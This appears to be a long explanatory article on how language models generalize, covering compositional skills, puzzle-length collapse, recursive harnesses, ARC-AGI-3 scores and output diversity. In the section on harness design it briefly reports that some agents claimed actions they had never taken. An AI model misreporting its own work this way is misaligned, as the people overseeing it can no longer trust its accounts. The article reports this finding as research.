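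The model improved much less at combining skills. Training raised its score on rotating polygons by nearly 70 points from 13%, but problems that required two separately trained skills usually improved by only a few points. Problems combining greatest common divisors with polynomial roots did not improve. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing one of their skills with a related one made the gains smaller. Some of these failures may reflect weak component skills rather than trouble combining them. On pattern matching, for example, the model reached only 22% after training, so it was unlikely to do well on problems that also required another skill.

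On the transformative axis, where the usual method no longer works, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points on one set of problems, but the model was still using the usual method on variants where it happened to work. On matrix rank, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on ordinary problems by 56 points. It lowered accuracy from 70% to 40% on problems that required a new approach, because more practice with a familiar method had made the model less likely to try another.

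These training results come from short runs on small models, so they are a poor guide to what large-scale reinforcement learning can do. *h1* (2025) instead trained models on chains of simple school mathematics problems, in which each answer fed into the next problem. It gradually lengthened the chains and rewarded only correct final answers. The models also improved on competition problems that were not built from chains. Models can therefore get better at longer problems with practice, and practice on artificial chains transfers at least partly to real problems.

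### Puzzles that grow one disk at a time

The best-known claim that reasoning models break down on longer problems comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
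- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning, and also tested o3-mini. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones both kinds of model scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. They mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Near the point of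 collapse, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply published the same month, attributes much of the collapse to the tests. It argues that models ran into output limits, that some puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Its human co-author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

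The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, because River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases in their revised paper and pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

Solutions for the largest towers can exceed the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, 13 disks need roughly 82,000. Twelve disks need about 41,000, but the prompt included an instruction to write full lists of moves in the reasoning as well as in the answer, and writing the solution twice would also exceed the limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, and the models' first mistakes on those puzzles came around move 40.

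Compounding error is a more serious alternative explanation. With a constant accuracy of 99% per move, a model would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk ones. Because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, a small, constant error rate would make the share of solved puzzles collapse suddenly.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fit these results, though. Claude solved nearly all five-disk puzzles. If it got 98% of them right, it would solve about 85% of eight-disk puzzles at the same error rate per move, yet almost none of the eight-disk solutions in its reasoning were right. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The larger puzzles seem to have made individual moves less reliable, or led the model to abandon the procedure, as in *OMEGA*.

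Randomness in sampling wasn't the main cause. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help either, even though they only had to follow it.

Both sides agree that length alone doesn't determine difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing is hard for models because large versions are rare on the web, which would make it a case of missing fragments. They have no direct evidence, and River Crossing also requires more search than the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule gives every move.

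The study still shows that several reasoning models from early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a known procedure for a few hundred steps in text. This is much weaker evidence that they couldn't reason, and it doesn't establish a permanent limit. People would also make mistakes while writing out 255 moves, and the study has no human scores. A programmer would write a short program instead, but Shojaee and colleagues ruled out such tools to test the reasoning itself. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it is a poor way to estimate what a model can do in ordinary use.

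### Splitting a long task into familiar calls

If long contexts and new combinations of skills are the problem, a harness might help by keeping the model from facing them. In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* (July 2026), Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab argue that this can work. According to shashikant86's summary in *RLM Code*, a harness can also improve generalisation, without a bigger model or more training, by controlling what the model sees, how it divides the work and where it stores results.

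Their main example is the recursive language model. MIT CSAIL explains that it treats a very long prompt like a file on disk, which the model works on as an agent in a coding environment. Given a question about a 500-page legal packet, the model might write code that cuts the packet into sections, calls a fresh copy of the model on each section with the same short question, and combines the answers. The whole packet may be longer than anything in training, but each call looks like an ordinary question about a few pages.

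According to the newsletter writer maeste, Zhang reports that a recursive model trained on short tasks generalised to tasks 8 to 32 times as long. The model can also apply a strategy learned on one task to a task in another domain that has the same structure. For example, counting complaints in customer reviews and counting errors in server logs both require splitting the text, counting and adding.

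*Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) notes that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced this transfer with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Hurley looked for the opposite effect, in which a model trained to add up results would also add them up when it should combine them differently. The trained model never combined results the wrong way more often than the original model did. The test was inconclusive because one drop in accuracy that suggested harm varied in size with the random seed.

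*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of two small transformers trained to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. In add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One network saw the entire written calculation at every step, while the other worked on each part in a fresh context and passed back only the answer. Both trained on the same calculations, none longer than 595 tokens.

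| Length of test calculation, relative to the training limit | Separate contexts | Whole calculation visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible digits, guessing would give an accuracy of about 10%. Yang and colleagues prove that the network with the full view could represent the same procedure as the network with the restricted view, using few extra resources. But it could also learn shortcuts, such as copying a number from elsewhere in the calculation that happened to match the answer in training. On problems of familiar length, such a shortcut has the same training loss as the real procedure. The restricted network can't learn this shortcut because the rest of the calculation is hidden from it.

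They also prove that if a network has learned to handle a part correctly and sees only that part, it will handle it correctly inside any larger problem. This guarantee doesn't cover new parts, which is probably why accuracy fell on the longest calculations. Some of their parts were longer than any in training. The training data also showed the network where to split each expression, which the brackets make obvious anyway. Research problems and large software projects have no similar markers showing where to divide them.

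This works for problems that divide into familiar parts in a known way. For other problems, the difficulty moves to choosing the parts and combining the results. If a person writes that plan into the harness, the person has supplied the new combination. If the model writes the plan, as recursive models do, it still has to find a good one, though this may be a much shorter problem than the original task. Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) argue in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* that current models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities. That would be true only where the individual calls can already supply every skill needed and only the organisation is missing.

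Splitting a task doesn't stop errors from adding up either. If each of a hundred calls is 99% reliable, all of them succeed only 37% of the time. But short, separate calls are easy to repeat. If the harness makes each call three times and takes the majority answer, and the errors are independent, the chance that any given result is wrong falls from 1% to about 0.03%. All hundred results are right 97% of the time.

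A simpler method keeps one line of reasoning but shortens what the model has to read. *Reasoning Cache* replaces one continuous chain with repeated rounds of generation, and relies on models being better at summarising than at generating very long solutions. Its models could reason for about ten times the length they were trained on. A poor summary can omit a detail that matters later, just as splitting a problem badly can separate two facts that belong together.

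Dividing the work more finely isn't always better. *Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* reports that more elaborate harnesses can improve individual steps while lowering the share of tasks the agent completes. Some harnesses split a task into too many pieces, and some discarded options the agent needed. In other cases, the agent reported actions it had never taken. Agents sometimes completed more tasks when the harness set out only the first few steps.

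## How models adapt to tasks they have never seen

When researchers test models on altered rules or longer problems, they usually tell them the rules. A model that plays a game without instructions has to discover the rules as it plays, which means learning something new after its training is over. Splitting the work into familiar parts doesn't help until the model knows what the parts are.

### Ways to learn while running

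The simplest way for a model to adapt to a new task is to learn from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Worked examples helped GPT-4 with base-9 sums, for instance. The examples affect what the network computes but don't change its parameters, or weights, so the next conversation starts without what the model learned.

Models given examples often match the question to the most similar one, which works badly when none is similar. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates finding the rule from answering the question. A model read a few examples and wrote down a general rule without seeing the question, and a second copy answered the question from the rule alone. On kinds of task held back from training, the small open model Qwen3-4B scored 53% with the examples but only 38% with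 its own rules. GPT-5 also did worse with rules, scoring 62% instead of 74%. Vague rules evidently lose information that the examples contained. After reinforcement learning that rewarded rules leading to correct answers, the small model reached 63%, so training can improve a model's ability to write usable rules.

A model can also keep notes, which the harness passes to the next step and sometimes to later sessions. People can read and correct these notes, but anything the model doesn't write down is lost.

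In a stricter method, the model writes a program that takes the current screen and an action and predicts the next screen. If pressing the right arrow key moves a blue square one cell to the right, the program should return a screen with the square in its new position. The harness runs the program on every move so far, and any mismatch shows that the program is wrong. Once the program reproduces all the moves, the model can use it to test long plans without making a move in the game. A harness called Schema has models write each game's rules as a program.

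Several programs can fit the same observations, just as several procedures for addition fit the same base-10 sums. If the blue square has never touched a wall, a program that lets it pass through walls fits every move so far. The model therefore needs to make some moves to find out which program is right.

A model can also change its weights during the test. In test-time training, the software takes a new puzzle with, say, three solved examples, hides the answer to one and trains the model to produce it from the other two. Rotating the examples and swapping their colours gives many more to train on. The model then attempts the real question.

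### The continual-learning objection

Sutton objects that a system with fixed weights doesn't learn from experience, because nothing in the model changes permanently, and Byrnes similarly doubts that notes can make up for this. A model might work out on Monday how a company organises its accounts and have to work it out again on Tuesday. A new employee would be much better at the job after six months, and only part of that improvement would fit in a handover note.

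The usual reply is that the network doesn't have to do all the learning. The model's output can be written as f(x, θ, m), where x is the current input, θ is the weights, which training changes, and m is everything the harness has kept, which changes with experience. If m contains useful notes, the model can produce better work than before with the same weights. Whether to call this learning is partly a matter of definition, but researchers can measure whether performance improves with experience.

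In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that updating a model's weights cannot supply information missing from the data used for the update. A model asked about yesterday's news has to look up the answer, however well it adapts to the question. The argument is correct, but it doesn't answer Sutton, who wants an agent that keeps observing the world and would therefore have the data.

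The reply is most convincing for knowledge that fits in notes, such as the rules of a small puzzle game, which might take a page. It is much less clear that notes could hold what a surgeon learns in ten years of practice, especially as the same fixed network has to read and apply them each time. A test that lasts a few minutes can show that a model learns within a task, but not that it could build expertise over years.

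### Chollet's puzzles

The best-known tests of adaptation come from the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills.

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 coloured cells. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few pairs of input and output grids and then apply to a new input. In one public puzzle, the inputs show green lines on a black background, and the rule is to turn yellow any black cells that the lines completely enclose. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, so knowing many facts should be little help.

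*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives a history of the results. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, test-time training raised the best contest score to 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes that OpenAI had trained this version on the public training puzzles.

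Base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This gives the argument from imitation limited support, since making text predictors bigger and better wasn't enough to solve the puzzles, while systems that reasoned at length or changed their weights did much better. Some of the puzzles can be solved without pretraining. ARC Prize describes CompressARC, which trains a new network for each puzzle on that puzzle alone and solves roughly 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1.

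ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but requires more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03%, using test-time training and large amounts of synthetic data. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% in the results of December 4, 2026. Three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

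Secret test puzzles can still resemble the training data. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles could cover the possible rules so densely that the secret ones require little adaptation. The foundation believes that frontier models had some training of this kind, whether or not their developers intended it. It cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received grids of numbers but described 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. This is strong evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to its score.

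### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The prompt tells the model only that it is playing a game, that it should win and how to send its moves.

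The first level of each game is easy enough to work as a tutorial. Random play has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of a game called ls20. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes carrying lessons from level to level as continual learning, so the games test a small part of what Sutton says is missing.

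There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing companies' models and half are for the contest. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics from the public ones.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. So when the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people beat each game without having seen it before, not that a typical person would beat them all.

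The score depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize describes this efficiency as a measure of how well a player converts information from the environment into a working strategy. If an AI system finishes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level on their first attempt. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%. One that takes 100 would score 1%, though the official test stops a model after five times the baseline. Later levels count for more, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so completing four levels out of five gives at most 67%.

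A low score on ARC-AGI-3 can mean that a model solved many levels inefficiently. A perfect score is well above ordinary human performance, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The scoring doesn't penalize thinking, so a model can consider thousands of possible moves before it makes one.

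The best models scored less than 1% at launch. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports a best verified score of 1.5% at the end of June. Scores then rose very quickly. The table shows results on the private games that the foundation uses to test companies' models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
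| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from Faisal's account of the results. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

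### What the two harnesses remember

The standard harness is the same for every company's model. According to OpenAI, it discards the model's private reasoning after each action and keeps a record of past moves and the short notes in the model's replies. When the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation can hold only about 42 screens. A single level can take 50 moves, so a model can lose its first observations before it finishes the level.

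The provider adapter uses two general features of OpenAI's software for developers. With each new request, it sends the model its earlier reasoning in a form the tester cannot read. When a conversation grows too long, it also uses compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary instead of deleting the beginning. Neither feature adds information about the games.

OpenAI tested both features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for a better score, but the foundation later ran its own test of GPT-6 Astra in both setups and also found a large difference.

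ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for different amounts of reasoning before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning helped a lot in the standard harness, where the model had to work out the game again at every move, but made almost no difference with the adapter. More reasoning also made the test cheaper, because the model needed fewer moves.

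TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". If that setting turns off private reasoning, there was no reasoning to retain, so most of the improvement would have to come from keeping a better record of earlier moves and observations. A run with compaction alone would test this directly.

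*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of the levels it completed and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. However, the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 to $16 per game, plus $5 for each game they solved.

### Harnesses that write programs

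GPT-6 Astra did something similar to what Schema requires, but without a special harness. ARC Prize found that the model represented a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. ARC Prize had predicted in *ARC-AGI-3* that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models. Chain of thought is an earlier example. Researchers first elicited it with special prompts, and developers later trained models to do it without them.

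A harness that works well on one game may fail completely on another. A team at Duke University built one that lets a model search its record of past moves with Python code. On a variant of one public game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The team had developed the harness on three games and had not seen the others. The foundation concludes that such harnesses are a poor measure of general ability, because their designers supply part of the intelligence.

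Newer systems have done better with the same basic idea. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in the 2026 contest with a small open model that played by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs later won the contest with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal, and a team that included one of the Duke researchers won first place for its paper.

Writing the rules as a program may not be essential, though. Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, uses a harness that logs the full history and retrieves only the relevant parts. Its developers cite research in which this approach used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than Schema and another specialised harness, with similar scores. The comparison is from a company blog promoting the method, but it fits the results from the adapter. Much of the benefit of these harnesses may come from access to accurate records.

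### Memory, adaptation or practice

Part of the rise clearly came from removing an artificial handicap. The same model scored far higher with the adapter than without it, and Gemini 4 Argon's score nearly doubled. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so it is unfair to compare them with a model whose harness discards its reasoning. The scores below 1% at launch probably understated what those models could do, but nobody knows by how much because their adapter scores on the private games have not been published.

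But the handicap cannot explain the whole rise. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones. Scores in the standard harness also rose from 0.50% to 81.2% in nine months. Newer models may do better in the standard harness partly because they write better notes, but choosing what to write down is part of adapting to a new task.

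It is harder to tell whether the newer models practised on similar games. The contest shows that preparation can be very effective. Tufa Labs' entry, which was built for ARC-AGI-3, scored 72.56% on hidden games without access to a frontier model. That beat GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard harness, though the two systems played different sets of private games. A system can therefore score this high without unusually general intelligence.

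The companies have not published enough about their training data to settle this. GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard harness, but both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. This makes practice a more plausible explanation, but it is only weak evidence, because the index mostly measures other abilities and could miss a real improvement in adaptation.

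Even if models had practised on thousands of invented games, the results would still matter, because that practice may have taught them how to explore, form a theory and test it. People also come to a new game with experience of other games. But the private games would then be a familiar type of task with new rules, so the scores would be little evidence of how well models handle other types of task.

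ARC Prize itself says that a near-perfect score isn't proof of general intelligence, because the games are bounded and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one wrong prediction refutes a theory. In a laboratory, however, one surprising result may be noise, and an experiment can take weeks.

Some of these explanations would be fairly easy to tell apart. The foundation could use the adapter to run the models from March on the same private games. If they scored 30% instead of less than 1%, much of the apparent progress since then would be due to the harness. Developers could also train two versions of a model, one with practice on invented games and one without, and publish both scores.

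Outsiders could test models on games that differ from ARC-AGI-3 in specified ways, such as having actions with random effects or rules that change halfway through. If models scored much lower on these games and human players did not, that would suggest the models had learned to handle one type of game. Replays could also help show whether a model is relying on practice. It probably is if it acts on the correct rule before its observations could have revealed it, whereas a model that is working out the rule should first make moves that distinguish between the possibilities.

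Sutton's objection needs a longer test. Two copies of a model with fixed weights could each play hundreds of different games over several weeks, with one keeping its notes throughout and the other losing them after each game. If only the first copy kept improving at new games, its notes would be enabling some of the learning that Sutton thinks requires changing the weights. If the first copy stopped improving after a few dozen games, the objection would look stronger.

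## What limits variety and originality in model output

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the software registers when a player has finished a level, but a request for a metaphor, a story or a research idea has many acceptable answers and no such check. According to a common argument, language models must do badly at these requests because pretraining makes likely text more probable and a new idea is unlikely text, so training should remove new ideas.

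### Does minimising the loss rule out new ideas?

The argument wrongly equates improbable text with impossible text. Suppose a model writes a sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3. The chance of that exact sentence was about 1 in 29 billion, yet the model writes sentences this improbable all the time. How often it produces a new idea depends on the total probability of all the new ideas it could produce, and the expected loss is lowest when it produces them as often as people do.

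The argument is correct if we consider only the training corpus. A network achieves the lowest possible loss on a fixed set of documents by memorising them and giving no probability to anything else. Such a network could never produce a new idea, but its loss on a new document would be infinite, so developers also measure loss on text that they kept out of training.

The loss doesn't rule out new ideas, but it does little to make them more likely, because rare cases barely affect the average, as with base-9 sums. If people propose a new idea one time in a thousand and the model does so one time in ten thousand, its average loss on that choice is only about 0.0014 above the minimum.

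Rare good ideas are also hard to find by sampling and hard to recognise. If one answer in a thousand contains a good new idea, a judge who is right 95% of the time, about good and bad answers alike, would approve about 50 bad answers for each good one, so only about 2% of the approved answers would be good. A proof checker avoids this problem because it almost never accepts a bad proof, which is one reason AI's mathematical discoveries are a poor guide to its originality in other fields.

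### Planning before the first word

Some good answers require a decision that doesn't appear in the text until the end. Take the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Its writer needs to have "sneakers" in mind before choosing shoes and spies for the question.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, built four toy tasks that require this kind of planning. In the simplest, a hidden network links each "parent" to several "children". Every training example names two children and then the parent they share, which corresponds to the punchline, and the model has to produce new examples. In a harder task, the model has to produce three points in a network that are all linked to one another. These two tasks are loosely based on Boden's combinational creativity. The other two are based on exploratory creativity, and the model has to produce shuffled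 lists of links that form a ring or a line when put in order.

Next-token training makes the parent-and-child task harder than it needs to be. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, so when it predicts the parent, it can already see both children and only has to find the parent they share. It therefore never learns to choose a parent in advance, and has to learn which children belong together pair by pair. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but about 250,000 pairs of siblings, counting each order separately.

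This is consistent with the theorem that a model that matches every next-token probability also matches the probabilities of whole texts. With enough examples, the model would learn all the pairs, so Nagarajan and colleagues describe the problem as inefficient use of data and expect it to shrink as the training set grows.

Each model's score was the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training set and different from one another. For example, if 300 of 1,000 outputs are invalid, 400 are copies of training examples and the other 300 include only 100 different answers, the score is 10%.

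They then tried a form of multi-token training in which the model predicts the whole answer at once, without access to its earlier parts. This removes the shortcut, since the children are hidden when the model predicts the parent. On the two tasks with hidden networks, it raised the score of Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, nearly fivefold. Most of the next-token model's failures had been copies of training examples. Multi-token training gave much smaller transformers little or no benefit. But a diffusion model of similar size, which starts with a blank sequence and fills it in over several passes, scored up to five times as high as a small GPT-2 trained on next tokens.

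The other experiment changed where the randomness comes from. Nagarajan and colleagues put a meaningless random string in front of every training example, then gave the trained model new random strings during testing. The model produced varied, original answers even when it always chose the most likely token. Without these strings, Gemma scored close to zero even with ordinary temperature sampling. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest, as a guess, that a random string at the start may help the model settle on one plan instead of weighing many at every token, but they say they don't understand why strings unrelated to the answers work at all.

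The results may not carry over to ordinary writing. When the team fine-tuned larger versions of GPT-2 to summarise news, multi-token training made the summaries only slightly more varied, and not in every test. The toy tasks also require only new examples of a familiar kind, and the experiments did not include reinforcement learning or chains of thought. A reasoning model can write "sneakers" in its chain of thought and then build the question around it. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that this is efficient when there are very many possible plans, because the model might have to write out one candidate after another. Even so, reasoning models are more likely to need extra computation to solve the planning problem than to be unable to solve it.

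### Why trained models favour typical answers

A low temperature cancelled out many of the chess networks' mistakes, but it suppresses rare good answers in the same way. If one idea is a hundred times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is ten thousand times as likely at 0.5. Post-training can build a similar effect into the model's parameters.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of this effect to the people who rate answers. From a public set of ratings, they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, meaning the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability.

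If the reward contains this preference, the best policy for a model trained on it is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(r(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Here π₀ is the base model, r is the true quality of answer y to prompt x, α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to π₀. When several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them, and the trained model chooses among them as the base model would at a temperature of 1/γ. For example, if γ is 3 and the base model is twice as likely to tell one joke as another that is just as funny, the trained model is eight times as likely to tell the first.

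The measured value of α was about 0.6, but this doesn't show how large γ is in practice, because the estimate used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

The raters' preference also can't explain all of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at each stage in the training of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, then to 10.8% after preference training. So the model lost more than half of its variety before it learned from any preferences. Some of that loss may be harmless, since base models often wander off the subject.

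The narrowing matters for discovery as well as for poetry. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to train models for variety, points out that repeated samples from a narrowed model follow the same course, so rare but better answers are harder to find. The narrowing also gives reinforcement learning fewer different attempts to choose from.

Raising the temperature increases variety, but it affects every token, including those where only one choice is right. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 0.99 and a hundred wrong ones have a probability of 0.0001 each. At temperature 2, the probability of the correct token falls to about 0.5. A temperature high enough to replace a stale metaphor will therefore also introduce errors into the grammar and facts around it.

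### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A narrowed model's most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, but its most likely reply to the longer request is a range of jokes.

In one example, a model had to write a story beginning "Without a goodbye". When it was asked directly three times, each story was about a woman called Elara who had vanished and left Liam behind. With verbalized sampling, its stories were about a friend's curt email, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

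Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised measured variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. It helped larger models more than smaller ones. People who compared pairs of answers also found them more varied, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
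| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. The quality of poems, as scored by another model, stayed about the same for large models but fell for smaller ones.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from asking for probabilities. It measured how many of the correct answers a model gave to simple questions that have many. GPT-4o covered 68.6% of them in up to 50 attempts with the original verbalized-sampling prompt, and 68.1% with a plain request for all the answers, both placed in the system prompt. Moving the plain request to the user's message raised coverage to 89.8%. Much of the variety seems to come from having the model write its answers together, with the earlier ones in context.

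More varied output can make better training data. Zhang and colleagues had models invent 1,000 competition mathematics problems, then trained smaller models on solutions to them. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests without this training, 30.6% when the problems came from direct requests, and 37.5% when they came from the best version of verbalized sampling. Training on the repetitive problems from direct requests had therefore made the models slightly worse.

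### Similar answers from different models

If each model had its own typical answers, a user could get variety by asking several models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) tested this by collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and compared pairs of answers on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

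A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases. Two models gave an identical motto for a page about wealth and self-help, though both were Alibaba's Qwen models.

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which helps keep text coherent at high temperatures by discarding tokens much less likely than the top choice. Even at temperature 2, 61.2% of pairs of responses had a similarity above 0.8.

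*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) argued that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be much closer than that, and one version of *Artificial Hivemind* concedes that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead examined pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", and found that between 20% and 32% of them also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than first appeared.

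The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, and many other comparisons appeared a few times each. (Some answers made more than one comparison.) In 2,150 of the original project's answers, 90.2% mentioned a river. Rivers were therefore the single dominant idea, which doesn't suggest that the models are more original than Jiang and colleagues thought. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

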